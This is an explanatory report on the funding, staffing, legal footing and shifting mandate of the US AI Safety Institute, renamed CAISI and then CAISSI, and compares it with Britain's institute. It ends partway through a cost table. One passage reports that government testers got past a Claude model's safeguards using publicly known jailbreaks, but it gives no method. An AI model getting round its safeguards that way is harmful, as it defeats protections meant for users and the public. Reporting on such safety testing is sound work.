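# Budget, staffing and capacity constraints of the US AI Safety Institute

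## What the institute was asked to do and how a federal office is funded

The US AI Safety Institute began in late 2023 as a small federal office for testing advanced AI models and writing guidance on their safety. It still exists, under its third name, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce.

NIST is a measurement agency, not a regulator. Congress founded it in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, and its staff keep atomic clocks, calibrate instruments and write technical standards that industries adopt because they find them useful. *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (James, 2026), a Congressional Research Service budget guide, describes NIST's purpose as promoting innovation and industrial competitiveness through measurement science, standards and technology.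 Its best-known work on AI before the institute was the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, a voluntary handbook for organizations that build or use AI.

NIST had also tested AI systems before. Since 2017 it has evaluated facial recognition programs that developers choose to submit, and ranked them by how accurately they identify people of different sex, age and race. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role in advancing AI* (2025) presents this as the template for the institute, which would do the same for the most capable general-purpose models, known as "frontier" models. The newer job is harder than this comparison suggests, because testers can check whether two photographs show the same person but have no answer key for whether a chatbot would help a novice make a weapon.

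| Date | Name | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | US AI Safety Institute (AISI) | Commerce Department announcement, in the week of President Biden's executive order on AI |
| 3 June 2025 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Announcement by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick |
| Autumn 2026 | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | President Trump's order of 29 September 2026 on the term "super intelligence" |

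The second name deliberately dropped the word "safety". MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* reported Lutnick's complaint that censorship and regulation had long hidden behind the phrase "national security". The third name came from a change in terminology across the government. According to the Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence*, the president ordered the whole executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the department began updating its communications. The center was using the new name by 24 November 2026, when it announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) that it was seeking public comment on a draft document.

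### The tasks under two administrations

The Department of Commerce (2023) announced that the institute would help write standards for testing AI models and making them safe and secure, as well as standards for authenticating content made with AI. It would give researchers test environments in which to look for new risks. It would also work with similar bodies in allied countries, including Britain's AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025).

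A day later NIST (2023) set out what President Biden's executive order, a written instruction to federal agencies, required of NIST as a whole. NIST had to write a generative AI companion to its risk framework, guidance on watermarking and authenticating content, and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing what AI systems can do. It also had to build test environments. NIST said it would rely heavily on industry and other outsiders for this work, and in the same notice invited organizations to join a consortium of companies, universities and nonprofits that would contribute expertise, data, equipment and meeting space. The Department of Commerce had already promised, in its announcement the day before, to draw on partners in universities, industry, government and civil society.

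In early 2024, the Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* quoted Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, describing the institute's "ambitious mandate to develop guidelines, evaluate models, and pursue fundamental research". Kelly said that the tasks from the president's order would come first. The institute also needed the research to do its other work. When it published its strategy that May, NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* listed a lack of standard metrics for frontier AI and underdeveloped testing methods among the problems to solve. The staff had to work out how to test models while testing them.

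The institute's work included pre-deployment tests, in which the government evaluates a model before its developer releases it. It published two in late 2024. The first, in November, covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to Brookings, the testers examined the model's biological and cyber capabilities, its skill at software and AI development, and the strength of its safeguards, and compared it with three other models. The upgraded model had improved in every area, and the testers got past its safeguards with publicly known "jailbreaks", or tricks of phrasing. In December the institute published a similar evaluation of OpenAI's o1, thirteen days after the full version had gone on sale. Each test required specialists in biology, hacking and software, and had to fit the developer's release schedule.

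The institute was renamed in June 2025, but FedScoop judged its primary role to be more or less the same. It continued to evaluate models and remained industry's main point of contact in the government. The Trump administration gave it more work in the AI Action Plan, published that July. The plan contains "seventeen taskings" for the center, according to *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a NIST recruitment notice from December 2025.

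The plan's own heading for these items is "Recommended Policy Actions". The text, available in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws and policies, has seventeen such actions that mention the center, if one counts twice an item about building national-security evaluations that appears word for word in two chapters. The center is the sole named lead in three. It is to evaluate frontier models for national security risks together with their developers, to look for vulnerabilities and hidden foreign influence in the AI systems of adversaries, and to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. In most of the others it has partners or a supporting part:

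- creating technical standards for high-security data centers, as a joint lead with the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the National Security Council
- helping the Pentagon's research agency with a program on how models work inside and how to control them
- joining in a hackathon
- collecting intelligence on foreign AI projects
- helping American developers guard against spies and insider threats
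- holding meetings on evaluation methods at least twice a year

Counting items therefore exaggerates the growth somewhat, since consulting on someone else's cybersecurity manual takes far less work than evaluating a model. But a minor part in an interagency project still takes up a senior person's time, and a small office has few senior people. One of the seventeen items does address capacity by recommending that agencies, including the center, prioritize recruiting leading AI researchers, but it provides no money for this.

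The seventeen duties are not in law either. Congress did not vote on them, and no court would enforce them. But within the executive branch, a president's plan works much like an order, which is presumably why NIST calls them "taskings".

The current task list, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, keeps the core of the 2023 list but changes the priorities. The center makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and helps write security guidelines. It concentrates on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Comparing American systems with those of adversaries and tracking the adoption of foreign AI are now prominent tasks, though neither was in the 2023 announcement. Content authentication is no longer on the list. The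 institute was to align its methods with those of its foreign counterparts, but the center is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

### No statute and no power to compel

All of this rests on executive action. Congress has passed no law establishing the office, and in March 2025 Brookings described it as existing "on a temporary basis". The weakness had shown in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the Biden order that the institute had been founded to serve and told agencies to review everything they had done under it. The institute remained part of NIST, which can run a testing office under its own general powers. But a Commerce Secretary created the institute by announcement, and a later one can rename, redirect or close it the same way. Lutnick renamed it five months into the new administration.

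Members of Congress from both parties have tried to establish the institute in law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, tried in 2024 and again in 2026, when the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would also give the office its fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. In the Senate, Todd Young, a Republican, introduced his own bill, co-sponsored by Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Commerce Committee. The office still had no statute in October 2026, when Roll Call published *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

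A statute of that kind would not by itself make testing compulsory. The center cannot demand a model from a company, delay a release or order a fix. Companies submit their models "on a voluntary basis", in NIST's words, under agreements that either side can let lapse. Biden's order contained one compulsory measure, which used the Defense Production Act, an emergency law from the Korean War, to make developers share their own test results with the government. That requirement ended with the rest of the order in January 2025, and it had never given the institute a right to run tests itself. In August 2026 the White House completed another voluntary framework for testing frontier models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not published it.

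Senator Cantwell proposed a much stronger system in October 2026. Under her framework, which is a set of principles and not yet a bill, NIST would set standards for frontier models, and the government and outside groups would then test those models continuously. Penalties might be civil or criminal. The framework would give NIST a far larger job than the center now has, and NIST would need a correspondingly larger budget.

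### How money reaches a federal office

The US government's fiscal year (FY) runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named for the year in which it ends, so FY2026 began in October 2025. Before each fiscal year, the president sends Congress a budget request. The request is good evidence of what the president wants but a poor guide to what an office will get, because Congress may ignore it. For FY2027 the administration asked for $9.748 billion for the Department of Commerce, 12.4 percent less than Congress had provided the year before. James reports that the administration requested no money for NIST's program to help small manufacturers and wanted to close two other Commerce agencies.

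Congress sets up and funds federal programs through two kinds of law, which newspapers often confuse. An authorization establishes a body or program and may suggest how much to spend on it, but provides no money. An appropriation lets an agency spend a stated sum. Obernolte's bill would authorize $20 million a year for the center from FY2027 to FY2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). For FY2026, Congress had appropriated up to $10 million. If the bill became law, the center would get no additional money until Congress passed a later appropriation. Obernolte called even the $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He then withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody yet knew how much the center needs, and the committee put the question off.

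Congress can also appropriate money for an office that no authorization has established, and the institute and the center have been funded this way.

Congress funds NIST through the annual appropriations act for Commerce, Justice and science, which for FY2026 distributed $82.619 billion among recipients including the FBI, NASA and the National Weather Service. Trump signed that act on 23 January 2026, nearly four months after the fiscal year began.

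Delays like this are normal, and Congress usually bridges them with a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies funded at about the previous year's level. This hurts new programs much more than old ones with steady budgets, because these laws generally forbid agencies to start activities that the previous year's money did not cover, and an office that had little money last year continues to have little. The institute's timing was bad because Commerce announced it a month into FY2024, long after the president had sent Congress that year's budget request.

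The wording attached to a sum determines how well it is protected. "No less than $10 million" is a floor, which requires NIST to spend at least that much on the center. "Up to $10 million" is only a ceiling, so NIST can comply by spending less, or nothing, and the center has to compete with every NIST laboratory that draws on the same account.

The force of a funding instruction also depends on which document contains it. An appropriations act typically gives an agency one large sum for each account, such as research or construction. A second document, the explanatory statement, divides that sum among programs and may also contain earmarks, which reserve money for named outside projects. Only the act is law, and the Supreme Court held in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993) that directions in such accompanying documents do not legally bind an agency that has received a lump sum. Agencies nearly always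 follow them anyway, because they must face the same committees the next year. A floor in the act is therefore about the firmest funding commitment Congress can make to a small office, while a ceiling in the explanatory statement is close to the weakest.

The same office can therefore have several correct budget figures for a single year: what the president requested, what a bill would authorize, the most that Congress allowed and what NIST spent.

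### What capacity consists of

The capacity of an office like this depends on six things, each of which can run short separately: money, skilled staff, outside help, premises, job security and leadership. A full budget does not guarantee skilled staff, because federal pay and hiring rules can make specialists hard to recruit. Outside help comes from the consortium, other agencies, and the companies whose models the office tests. Premises are the buildings and equipment that staff use. Job security matters because an expert who may be dismissed next month adds less capacity than a secure one, and may not take the post at all. A leader needs the standing to set priorities among seventeen taskings and to defend the office in Washington. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), the center was tiny and had no permanent leader in November 2026. A larger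 appropriation could have helped with its size, but appointing a permanent director was up to the administration.

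## What Congress gave the institute each year

Congress has specified an amount for the institute or the center in two annual budgets, FY2024 and FY2026, and both times it was "up to $10 million". President Biden requested nearly $50 million for FY2025, and President Trump requested nearly $30 million for FY2027. In the table, amounts for "all of NIST" or "all NIST laboratories" are totals from which the center would receive a share.

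| Fiscal year | President's request | House committee | Senate committee | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Up to $10 million |
| 2025 | Just under $50 million | Bill lapsed | Bill lapsed | Stopgap for the whole year, with no sum for the institute |
| 2026 | $707.2 million for all NIST laboratories | Up to $10 million | $6 million | Up to $10 million |
| 2027 | $28.0 million | Up to $15 million | $1.1 billion for all of NIST | Undecided on 8 December 2026 |

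### FY2024: four months without money

The Department of Commerce announced the institute too late for any FY2024 budget proposal to include money for it, and the government was running on stopgap funding. The institute had to start with the staff and money that NIST already had for AI. NIST needed the same staff for the president's executive order, which set a 270-day deadline for several of its largest tasks.

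In January 2024, a bipartisan group of senators asked Senate appropriators for $10 million to set up the institute. Biden signed the FY2024 appropriations act on 9 March 2024. Its accompanying explanatory statement allowed NIST to spend "up to" $10 million on the institute but did not guarantee that amount.

The same act cut NIST's total budget by more than 10 percent, from about $1.63 billion to $1.46 billion. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of slides from NIST's budget and planning offices, lists $857.2 million of the reduced budget for NIST's own research. The full $10 million would have been only 1.2 percent of that research money. Congress had set the $10 million as a ceiling, so NIST's managers could decide how much of it the institute would get.

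### FY2025: a large request and a frozen budget

Two days after signing the FY2024 act, Biden sent Congress his request for FY2025. NIST asked for an increase of just under $50 million for the institute in its budget submission. Press accounts give different sums, partly because the administration also published larger totals that covered AI work elsewhere in the Commerce Department. Under any of these figures, the administration wanted to turn a new office into a mid-sized NIST program within a year.

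Committees in both chambers drafted FY2025 spending bills in the summer of 2024, but Congress never voted on them and they lapsed. In March 2025, Congress instead passed a continuing resolution for the whole year.

NIST's budget fell by about a fifth in FY2025, from $1,460.0 million to $1,157.0 million. The figures in Gates and Szakal show that the entire $303.0 million difference was earmarks for outside research and construction projects, which the stopgap left out. NIST's own research money stayed at $857.2 million. The institute therefore took no direct cut that year, though it had lost its chance to grow.

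Congress funded FY2025 with a full-year stopgap, which comes without a new explanatory statement, so it set neither a minimum nor a new maximum for the institute. The law did require each agency to send the appropriations committees a spending plan. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2026* (2025), a report that accompanied the next year's bill, says that the Commerce Department, NASA and the National Science Foundation "failed to provide substantive spending plans". In response, the committee reduced the three agencies' freedom to move money between accounts. The usual assumption that the institute continued at around $10 million is reasonable, but in July 2025 even the senators who fund NIST had no proper account of how the Commerce Department was dividing its money.

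### The modernization fund loan

The institute's only other source of federal money was the Technology Modernization Fund, which Congress created in 2017 and the General Services Administration runs. The fund lends agencies money to replace old computer systems and build new ones, and agencies normally repay some or all of the loan from their budgets over several years. It lent NIST $10 million for the institute, as much as Congress had allowed the institute in a full year.

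The loan did not need a vote from an appropriations committee, but it was a single payment. It therefore suited computing equipment and testing software much better than salaries, which continue after the loan is spent. NIST will also have to take whatever it must repay from future budgets, so the loan is partly an advance on money Congress has not yet appropriated.

### FY2026: $55 million, $15 million or $10 million

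President Trump's FY2026 request would have cut NIST's research funding from $857.2 million to $707.2 million. Neither appropriations committee accepted a cut that large. Both set aside money specifically for the center, but they disagreed about the amount and what it should be used for.

The Senate Appropriations Committee acted first, approving its bill by 19 votes to 10 on 17 July 2025, according to fedbudgetguy's newsletter on spending bills, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*. The bill's report provided $6 million for the center "to advance AI research, standards, and testing", without the words "up to". The committee kept NIST's basic AI research at the FY2024 level. It encouraged NIST to build the capacity to test the most capable models before release, and directed it to give priority to capabilities that could cause "large-scale catastrophic harm". The committee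 put its instructions under the heading "AI Safety Testing and Evaluations", although the administration had removed the word "safety" from the center's name six weeks earlier.

The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill, which was more generous and much more specific, on 10 September by 34 votes to 28. *House Report 119-272* lists the center's funding under the heading "Evaluation of Chinese and U.S. AI Capabilities" and allows up to $10 million for that work. The committee wanted NIST to measure what the best Chinese models could do, compare them with American ones, find vulnerabilities, estimate how far apart the two countries were, forecast future Chinese capabilities, and assess Chinese attempts to exploit American models. Forecasting another country's AI progress is closer to intelligence analysis than to measurement science, and the same $10 million would have had to fund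 both the forecasting and the testing.

House and Senate negotiators published their agreement on 5 January 2026. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, an analysis of the bill's technology funding, quotes the two relevant sentences. One provides "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's continuing AI research and measurement science, and the other provides "up to $10,000,000" to expand NIST's AI efforts through the center.

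The second sentence combines language from the two committee reports. The amount, the ceiling and most of the wording come from the House report, while the purpose, "to advance AI research, standards, and testing", matches the Senate report word for word. The center therefore got the larger of the two amounts and the less specific of the two purposes, but not the Senate's unconditional "provides".

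Some reports then mistakenly put the center's budget at $55 million. That figure is the minimum for AI work across all of NIST, which had AI researchers long before the institute existed. At most $10 million of it was for the center, and the rest was for other NIST laboratories and programs.

The wording also required NIST to spend $55 million on AI without requiring that any of it go to the center. NIST could have satisfied both sentences by spending all $55 million in its older laboratories. It would have broken the first sentence if it had given the center $10 million and spent $30 million on AI elsewhere, because the total would have been only $40 million.

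NIST was free to spend less than the $10 million ceiling, but in June 2026, when it explained its request for the following year, it put the center's current budget at $11.0 million. The wording may allow the extra $1 million. The $10 million was to "expand" NIST's AI efforts through the center, so NIST could perhaps count some of its existing AI money on top.

Federal Budget IQ reports that the agreement that year also required every agency in the bill to follow the explanatory statement, submit a spending plan within 45 days, and get the committees' approval before reducing any program listed in the statement. These rules strongly protect a program with a fixed sum, but they do less for a program with only a ceiling, because there is no agreed amount from which to measure a reduction.

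Other accounts put the center's budget at $15 million by adding half of the modernization fund loan to the $10 million appropriation, assuming the center spends the loan evenly over two years. This is a defensible estimate of what the center could spend in each of those years, but it is misleading as an annual budget because the extra $5 million stops when the loan runs out, and repayments may then reduce what is left. The figure is also unrelated to the $15 million that a House committee proposed for FY2027.

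On the most generous reading, the office received about $40 million for its first three fiscal years. That total consists of $10 million a year from Congress, assuming NIST held to that level in FY2025, and $10 million borrowed from the loan fund.

The FY2026 act raised NIST's total by $690.2 million, to $1,847.1 million, but almost all of the increase was earmarks. Members of Congress reserved $405.3 million in NIST's research account for outside projects and another $257.9 million for outside construction. NIST's own research money fell by $13.25 million, to $843.9 million. Most of the rest of the increase went to repairing NIST's buildings.

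The earmarks in the research account alone were 40 times the center's $10 million ceiling, so it is hard to argue that Congress could not afford to give the center more. The earmarks did not necessarily take money from the center, since Congress might have spent less without them, as it did in FY2025. But a member of Congress had requested each earmark and could announce it at home, and the center had no similar local constituency.

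### FY2027: the first large request under Trump

The administration's next request treated the center quite differently from the rest of NIST, proposing to raise the center's budget by $17.0 million, from $11.0 million to $28.0 million, according to a second *NIST Budget Update* from June (Gates and Szakal, 2026). Another account gives the request as $27 million, probably by adding the same increase to the $10 million appropriation. NIST's figure is better because its budget office knows what base it started from.

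The money was for both testing and commercial promotion. The center would lead American work on the security of commercial AI systems, including cyber, chemical and biological threats, and would analyze the leading Chinese models and assess the state of AI progress. It would also help speed up American innovation and spread American AI abroad, in line with the AI Action Plan. Gates and Szakal did not divide the $17.0 million between the two purposes, so it is unclear how much of the increase would have paid for evaluations.

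Meanwhile, the administration proposed to cut NIST's research budget by 14 percent, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, while increasing the center's funding by 155 percent. The center would still have received just under 4 percent of the research budget. But because of its increase, NIST's other programs combined would have lost more than the overall cut, and the center depends on some of the laboratories facing cuts for scientific help.

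The House Appropriations Committee approved its FY2027 bill on 13 May 2026 by 32 votes to 28 (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). In its report on the bill, the committee provided "up to $15,000,000" for the center, a little more than half of what the president had requested (House Appropriations Committee, 2026).

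The committee also told NIST to use part of the same $15 million for a new grant program on AI chip security and ways to verify a chip's location. Location checks would help the government detect whether advanced chips had been smuggled to China. NIST would then have to write voluntary standards based on what the grants produced. The program may well be a good use of public money, but the grants go to outside organizations, and the committee set no limit on how much of the $15 million could go to them. If $5 million went to grants, the center would have less for its own work than it had in FY2026.

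The committee gave the center more work in the next paragraph of its report. It supported NIST's AI efforts "through CAISI" and wanted a framework within 180 days covering AI supply chains, model validation, data protection and continuous monitoring. It also gave NIST 180 days to produce security guidance for open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, but it specified no funding for either task.

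The House bill would have given NIST's laboratories $725.4 million, slightly less than the president requested. The bill's total for NIST research was $1 billion, but that included $274.6 million for outside projects. As in FY2026, NIST's total was a misleading guide to the center's prospects.

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five of its FY2027 bills much later, on 12 November 2026, six weeks into the fiscal year. The Republican summary of the bill that covers NIST, the committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for the agency and names AI as one of four fields that the money should support, but it has no separate figure for the center. The opening summary of the committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* likewise supports AI research across several agencies.

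By then the government was running on another stopgap, due to expire on 11 December. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* described both the sums and the protective language in the bills as unsettled. The foundation, which campaigns for federal research, was at least as worried about the language as about the sums. It argued that without stronger rules the administration could delay or redirect money that Congress had approved.

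On 8 December, Tom Cole, the Oklahoma Republican who chairs the House Appropriations Committee, offered a further stopgap to avoid a lapse in funding. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) would move the deadline to 19 March 2027 and provide full-year budgets only for Congress itself, military construction and veterans' programs. NIST, like the rest of the government, would have to wait for a full-year budget.

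Congress can write exceptions into a stopgap for programs that need more than last year's money, and Cole's text has them for submarines and rural housing vouchers. Without such an exception, the center would run at its FY2026 rate of $10 million a year until 19 March, which gives it about $4.7 million for the first 170 days. If Congress then agreed to the full $28.0 million, NIST would have little more than six months left in the fiscal year to hire people and sign contracts with the increase.

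Between 1 November 2023 and 8 December 2026, the center had a regular annual appropriation for only about 15 of 37 months. For the rest, it operated under stopgap funding or, in the autumn of 2025, through the longest government shutdown on record. Managers who don't know next quarter's budget will hesitate to offer permanent jobs, so the center can do less with late funding than with the same amount on time.

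### Who wanted more, and who preferred to wait

The companies whose models the institute tested were among its most prominent supporters. In October 2024 more than 60 companies, universities and nonprofits, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a letter urging Congress to establish the institute in law before the end of the year. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, organized the letter. The Senate Commerce Committee had approved the Cantwell-Young bill in July 2024, but neither that bill nor Obernolte's first one became law before that Congress ended in January 2025.

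An authorization would still have helped the institute get money later. Appropriators are more willing to fund an office that Congress has created, and an authorized sum gives supporters a number to cite each year.

After the change of government, support for a larger budget no longer came only from Democrats. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, was among those in the administration who pressed for more, and the White House requested $28.0 million. The lower figure for FY2027 came from a Republican-controlled House committee.

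In December 2023, soon after the institute started, leaders of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to NIST about its plans to fund outside research through the institute. They were concerned that much AI safety research had not gone through the usual scientific review, and asked how NIST would choose whom to fund. This was a reasonable worry about an office that had no budget, director or settled methods, but it is a better argument for careful grant-making than for a small budget for the institute's own testers.

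In June 2026, the House Science Committee considered Obernolte's new bill, which would authorize $20 million a year for the center. Nobody is reported to have defended that amount as enough, and the argument for waiting to raise it was mostly about uncertainty. Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the committee, said he supported a higher figure, according to Roll Call. But he also wanted to authorize the center "in a manner that does not undermine future progress on the bill", which suggests he feared a larger sum would cost it votes. Obernolte, who had withdrawn his $100 million amendment, thought the center had too many responsibilities for $20 million but expected a better estimate by the time the bill reached the House floor.

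In its September 2025 report, the House Appropriations Committee directed NIST to set out the "resources, staffing, and operational capability" it needed to evaluate Chinese models and compare them with American ones. This was due within 90 days of the FY2026 act, in late April 2026. In late June, the sponsor of the center's bill still believed that nobody could know the right amount of funding.

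Nine days before the committee voted, NIST publicly presented the president's budget request of $28.0 million for FY2027. Obernolte's bill would authorize $20 million for the same year. Appropriators could still provide more, but anyone who wants a smaller budget could easily point to an authorization below the president's request. The bill would also keep the amount flat until FY2032, with no increase for inflation or for the growing number of models to test.

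Uncertainty was a good reason not to fix a sum for six years. Congress could instead have authorized "such sums as may be necessary", a common formula, and set the amount each year. Uncertainty was a weaker reason to keep the center at about $10 million in the meantime, because a small office can hardly learn what a larger program would cost without running part of one.

Congress may not take up the bill on its own. Roll Call reports that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, are also drafting a broader AI law that would establish the center, set safety provisions for frontier models and override many state AI laws. Establishing the center through that law would require Congress to agree to override state laws, which is far more contested than whether the center should get $20 million or $100 million.

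## How the budget compares with Britain's and with the cost of the work

Obernolte's doubt in June 2026 was about what the center's work costs. Newspapers and advocacy groups more often compare the center with similar offices abroad. Both comparisons make $10 million a year look small, but whether an office's budget is larger or smaller than its foreign counterparts' doesn't show whether it is enough for the office's duties.

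### The UK institute's money

The UK institute is the closest counterpart. It started in the same week as the American one, tests models from the same leading companies and has no power to regulate them. It is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Unlike the American institute, it started with a research team and funding. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the British government had announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. In DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers claimed that no other country was spending as much on AI safety.

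The £100 million appears to have covered two British financial years, which run from April to March: 2023–24 and 2024–25. Split evenly, that would be £50 million a year. This reading is based on DSIT's promise to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding "as an annual amount for the rest of this decade", provided the UK institute could show that it still needed that much. Some of the money may also have paid for the taskforce's work on finding uses of AI in public services and trying to strengthen Britain's own AI capabilities. Both jobs stayed with the department when the research team became the UK institute.

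Later figures are firmer. In April 2025 DSIT (2025) allocated £66 million to the UK institute for 2025–26. Two months later the government's Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets several years ahead, gave it £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. That sum covers four years, and the plans that DSIT (2025) published in October 2025 divide it into £60 million a year from 2026–27 to 2029–30. The annual amount is 9 percent below the 2025–26 allocation before inflation, although DSIT said the money would maintain current operations. The AI Security Institute, as the UK institute is now called, has given its funding as £66 million per financial year, which matches the 2025–26 allocation but not the lower amount that followed.

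In October 2026 the government announced much more funding. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists "an additional £120 million investment" in the UK institute, without giving a period. The £120 million is probably a total, because the Treasury wrote "per year" beside another item in the package, £10 million for studying how AI will change jobs. If the government spreads the £120 million evenly over the three financial years from April 2027 to March 2030, the UK institute will have £100 million a year.

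### The one-eighth figure

Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted the £120 million to $161 million, or about $1.34 to the pound. The table applies that rate to every year and compares the results with the $10 million that Congress allowed the center for FY2026.

| UK institute's annual budget | In pounds | In dollars | Multiple of $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
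| 2025–26 | £66 million | $88 million | 8.8 |
| 2026–27 to 2029–30, as planned in 2025 | £60 million | $80 million | 8.0 |
| 2027–28 to 2029–30, if the new £120 million is spread evenly | £100 million | $134 million | 13.4 |

In November 2026 an Associated Press story carried by ABC News put the center's budget at about one-eighth of the UK institute's. That ratio is correct for the £60 million planned in 2025, but it leaves out the new money the Treasury had announced two weeks before the story appeared. If the new money were spread evenly, the center's $10 million would be closer to one-thirteenth of the UK institute's budget.

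The ratio also depends on which American figure is used. Adding half of the modernization fund loan puts the center's budget at $15 million, a little under one-fifth of the £60 million. If Congress agreed to the full $28.0 million that President Trump requested for FY2027, the center would have about a third of the UK institute's planned budget, or a fifth if that budget rises to £100 million.

The older gap was smaller than many people thought at the time. The taskforce's £100 million was more than 13 times the institute's $10 million, but it covered more than one year, while the $10 million was for a single year. The annual ratio was probably closer to 7 to 1.

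Britain also announced its funding further ahead. DSIT has published a figure for each year to March 2030, though it warned that these are a guide and that it may move money between years. A Conservative government made the 2023 promise, and the Labour government that took office in July 2024 kept funding the UK's AI Security Institute. With that backing, the institute grew quickly. Its *Fourth progress report*, from the spring of 2024, counted more than 30 researchers on its technical team, and it now has more than 100 technical staff, besides its policy, operations and strategy teams.

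### Europe, Canada and Singapore

Britain may be unusually generous, but the US also came last in a wider comparison. *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers on AI*, published in September 2024 by the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, compared the institute's $10 million with the money that Britain, the European Union, Canada and Singapore had announced for their equivalents. France and Japan had not yet announced budgets.

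This ranking compared total budgets, regardless of how many years they covered. The group acknowledged the problem and said that the American budget, which ranked last by total, was "middling at best" on an annual basis. Canada's 2024 budget, for example, promised C$50 million over five years, which is more than the American $10 million in total but only about US$7 million a year. The EU figure is less certain, because the EU had not said how long its initial budget would last and the Center for AI Policy assumed five years. Part of the EU AI Office's budget also pays for enforcing the EU's AI law, whereas the American institute never had a regulatory role.

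The Center for AI Policy also compared each country's safety budget with its private investment in AI. American safety spending looks very low by this measure because the US has far more private investment than any other country. The comparison is a useful sign of political priorities but a poor measure of how much funding a testing office needs, since many AI companies sell products built on someone else's model and give the office no extra work. The number of frontier developers would be a better guide, and most of the leading ones are American.

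### Whether the comparison with Britain is fair

Comparing one office in each country leaves out testing that other parts of each government pay for. Counting all $55 million that NIST had to spend on AI in FY2026 would bring American spending to about two-thirds of the UK institute's planned budget, but much of that money pays for general AI research and measurement. DSIT funds Britain's measurement laboratories separately from the institute, with £131 million for the National Measurement System in 2026–27. A comparison that includes NIST's other AI work should also include any AI work these laboratories do.

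The work of the Department of Energy and the security agencies is a better reason to think that $10 million understates the American effort. Testing whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon takes classified knowledge and specialists. Those agencies already employ such specialists, whose salaries do not come out of the center's budget. Britain has a similar arrangement on a smaller scale, since DSIT planned from the start for the UK institute to draw on British defence and security experts. The real gap is therefore probably narrower than 8 to 1, but nobody can say by how much without figures for what these agencies spend on testing AI.

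Counting computing power makes the gap wider. The UK's AI Security Institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of computing in Britain's AI Research Resource and its supercomputing program. DSIT pays for the AI Research Resource from a different part of its budget, so the institute's £66 million understates the resources it can use. Adding the full £1.5 billion would overstate them, because the institute shares the machines with many other researchers. Still, the UK institute could use a national facility, while the American institute had to borrow $10 million to build evaluation tools and test models.

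The two offices also do somewhat different work. The UK institute supports outside researchers with more than £15 million in grants. It studies whether AI systems behave as their makers intend, how people could control systems that don't, and how AI might influence people's beliefs. The center's official focus is narrower, so part of the British budget pays for research the center has not been told to do. The center also has its own extra work on Chinese models.

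Britain's high spending arguably reduces how much the US needs to spend, because both governments test the same few companies' models and DSIT planned to share its results with other countries where this was safe. An American office could read the British findings and fill in the gaps. This works reasonably well for published research on testing methods but less well for national security. DSIT pointed out that only governments can run some national security tests, because the testers need very sensitive knowledge. The US would also be relying on a foreign government to decide which American models to test and how soon.

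### A price for the center's tasks

A comparison with Britain cannot show how much money the center needs, because the UK institute might itself have too much or too little. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, tried to estimate the cost of the work directly in May 2026, after the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. IFP described the models as a significant jump in the ability of AI to carry out large cyberattacks on its own. It argued that the government was largely unprepared, noting that the federal agency responsible for protecting critical infrastructure from hackers still had no access to Mythos weeks after the release. A bigger center would not necessarily have changed that, since the developer decides who gets early access.

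IFP took the center's tasks from the AI Action Plan and Lutnick's June 2025 announcement and sorted them into four workstreams. It estimated how many people each would need after talking to members of leading evaluation organizations and looking at staffing at bodies such as the UK institute. The staff numbers in the table are IFP's cost estimates divided by $350,000, its approximate cost per employee.

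| Workstream | Annual cost | People |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing frontier AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Sharing findings, shaping international standards and working with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
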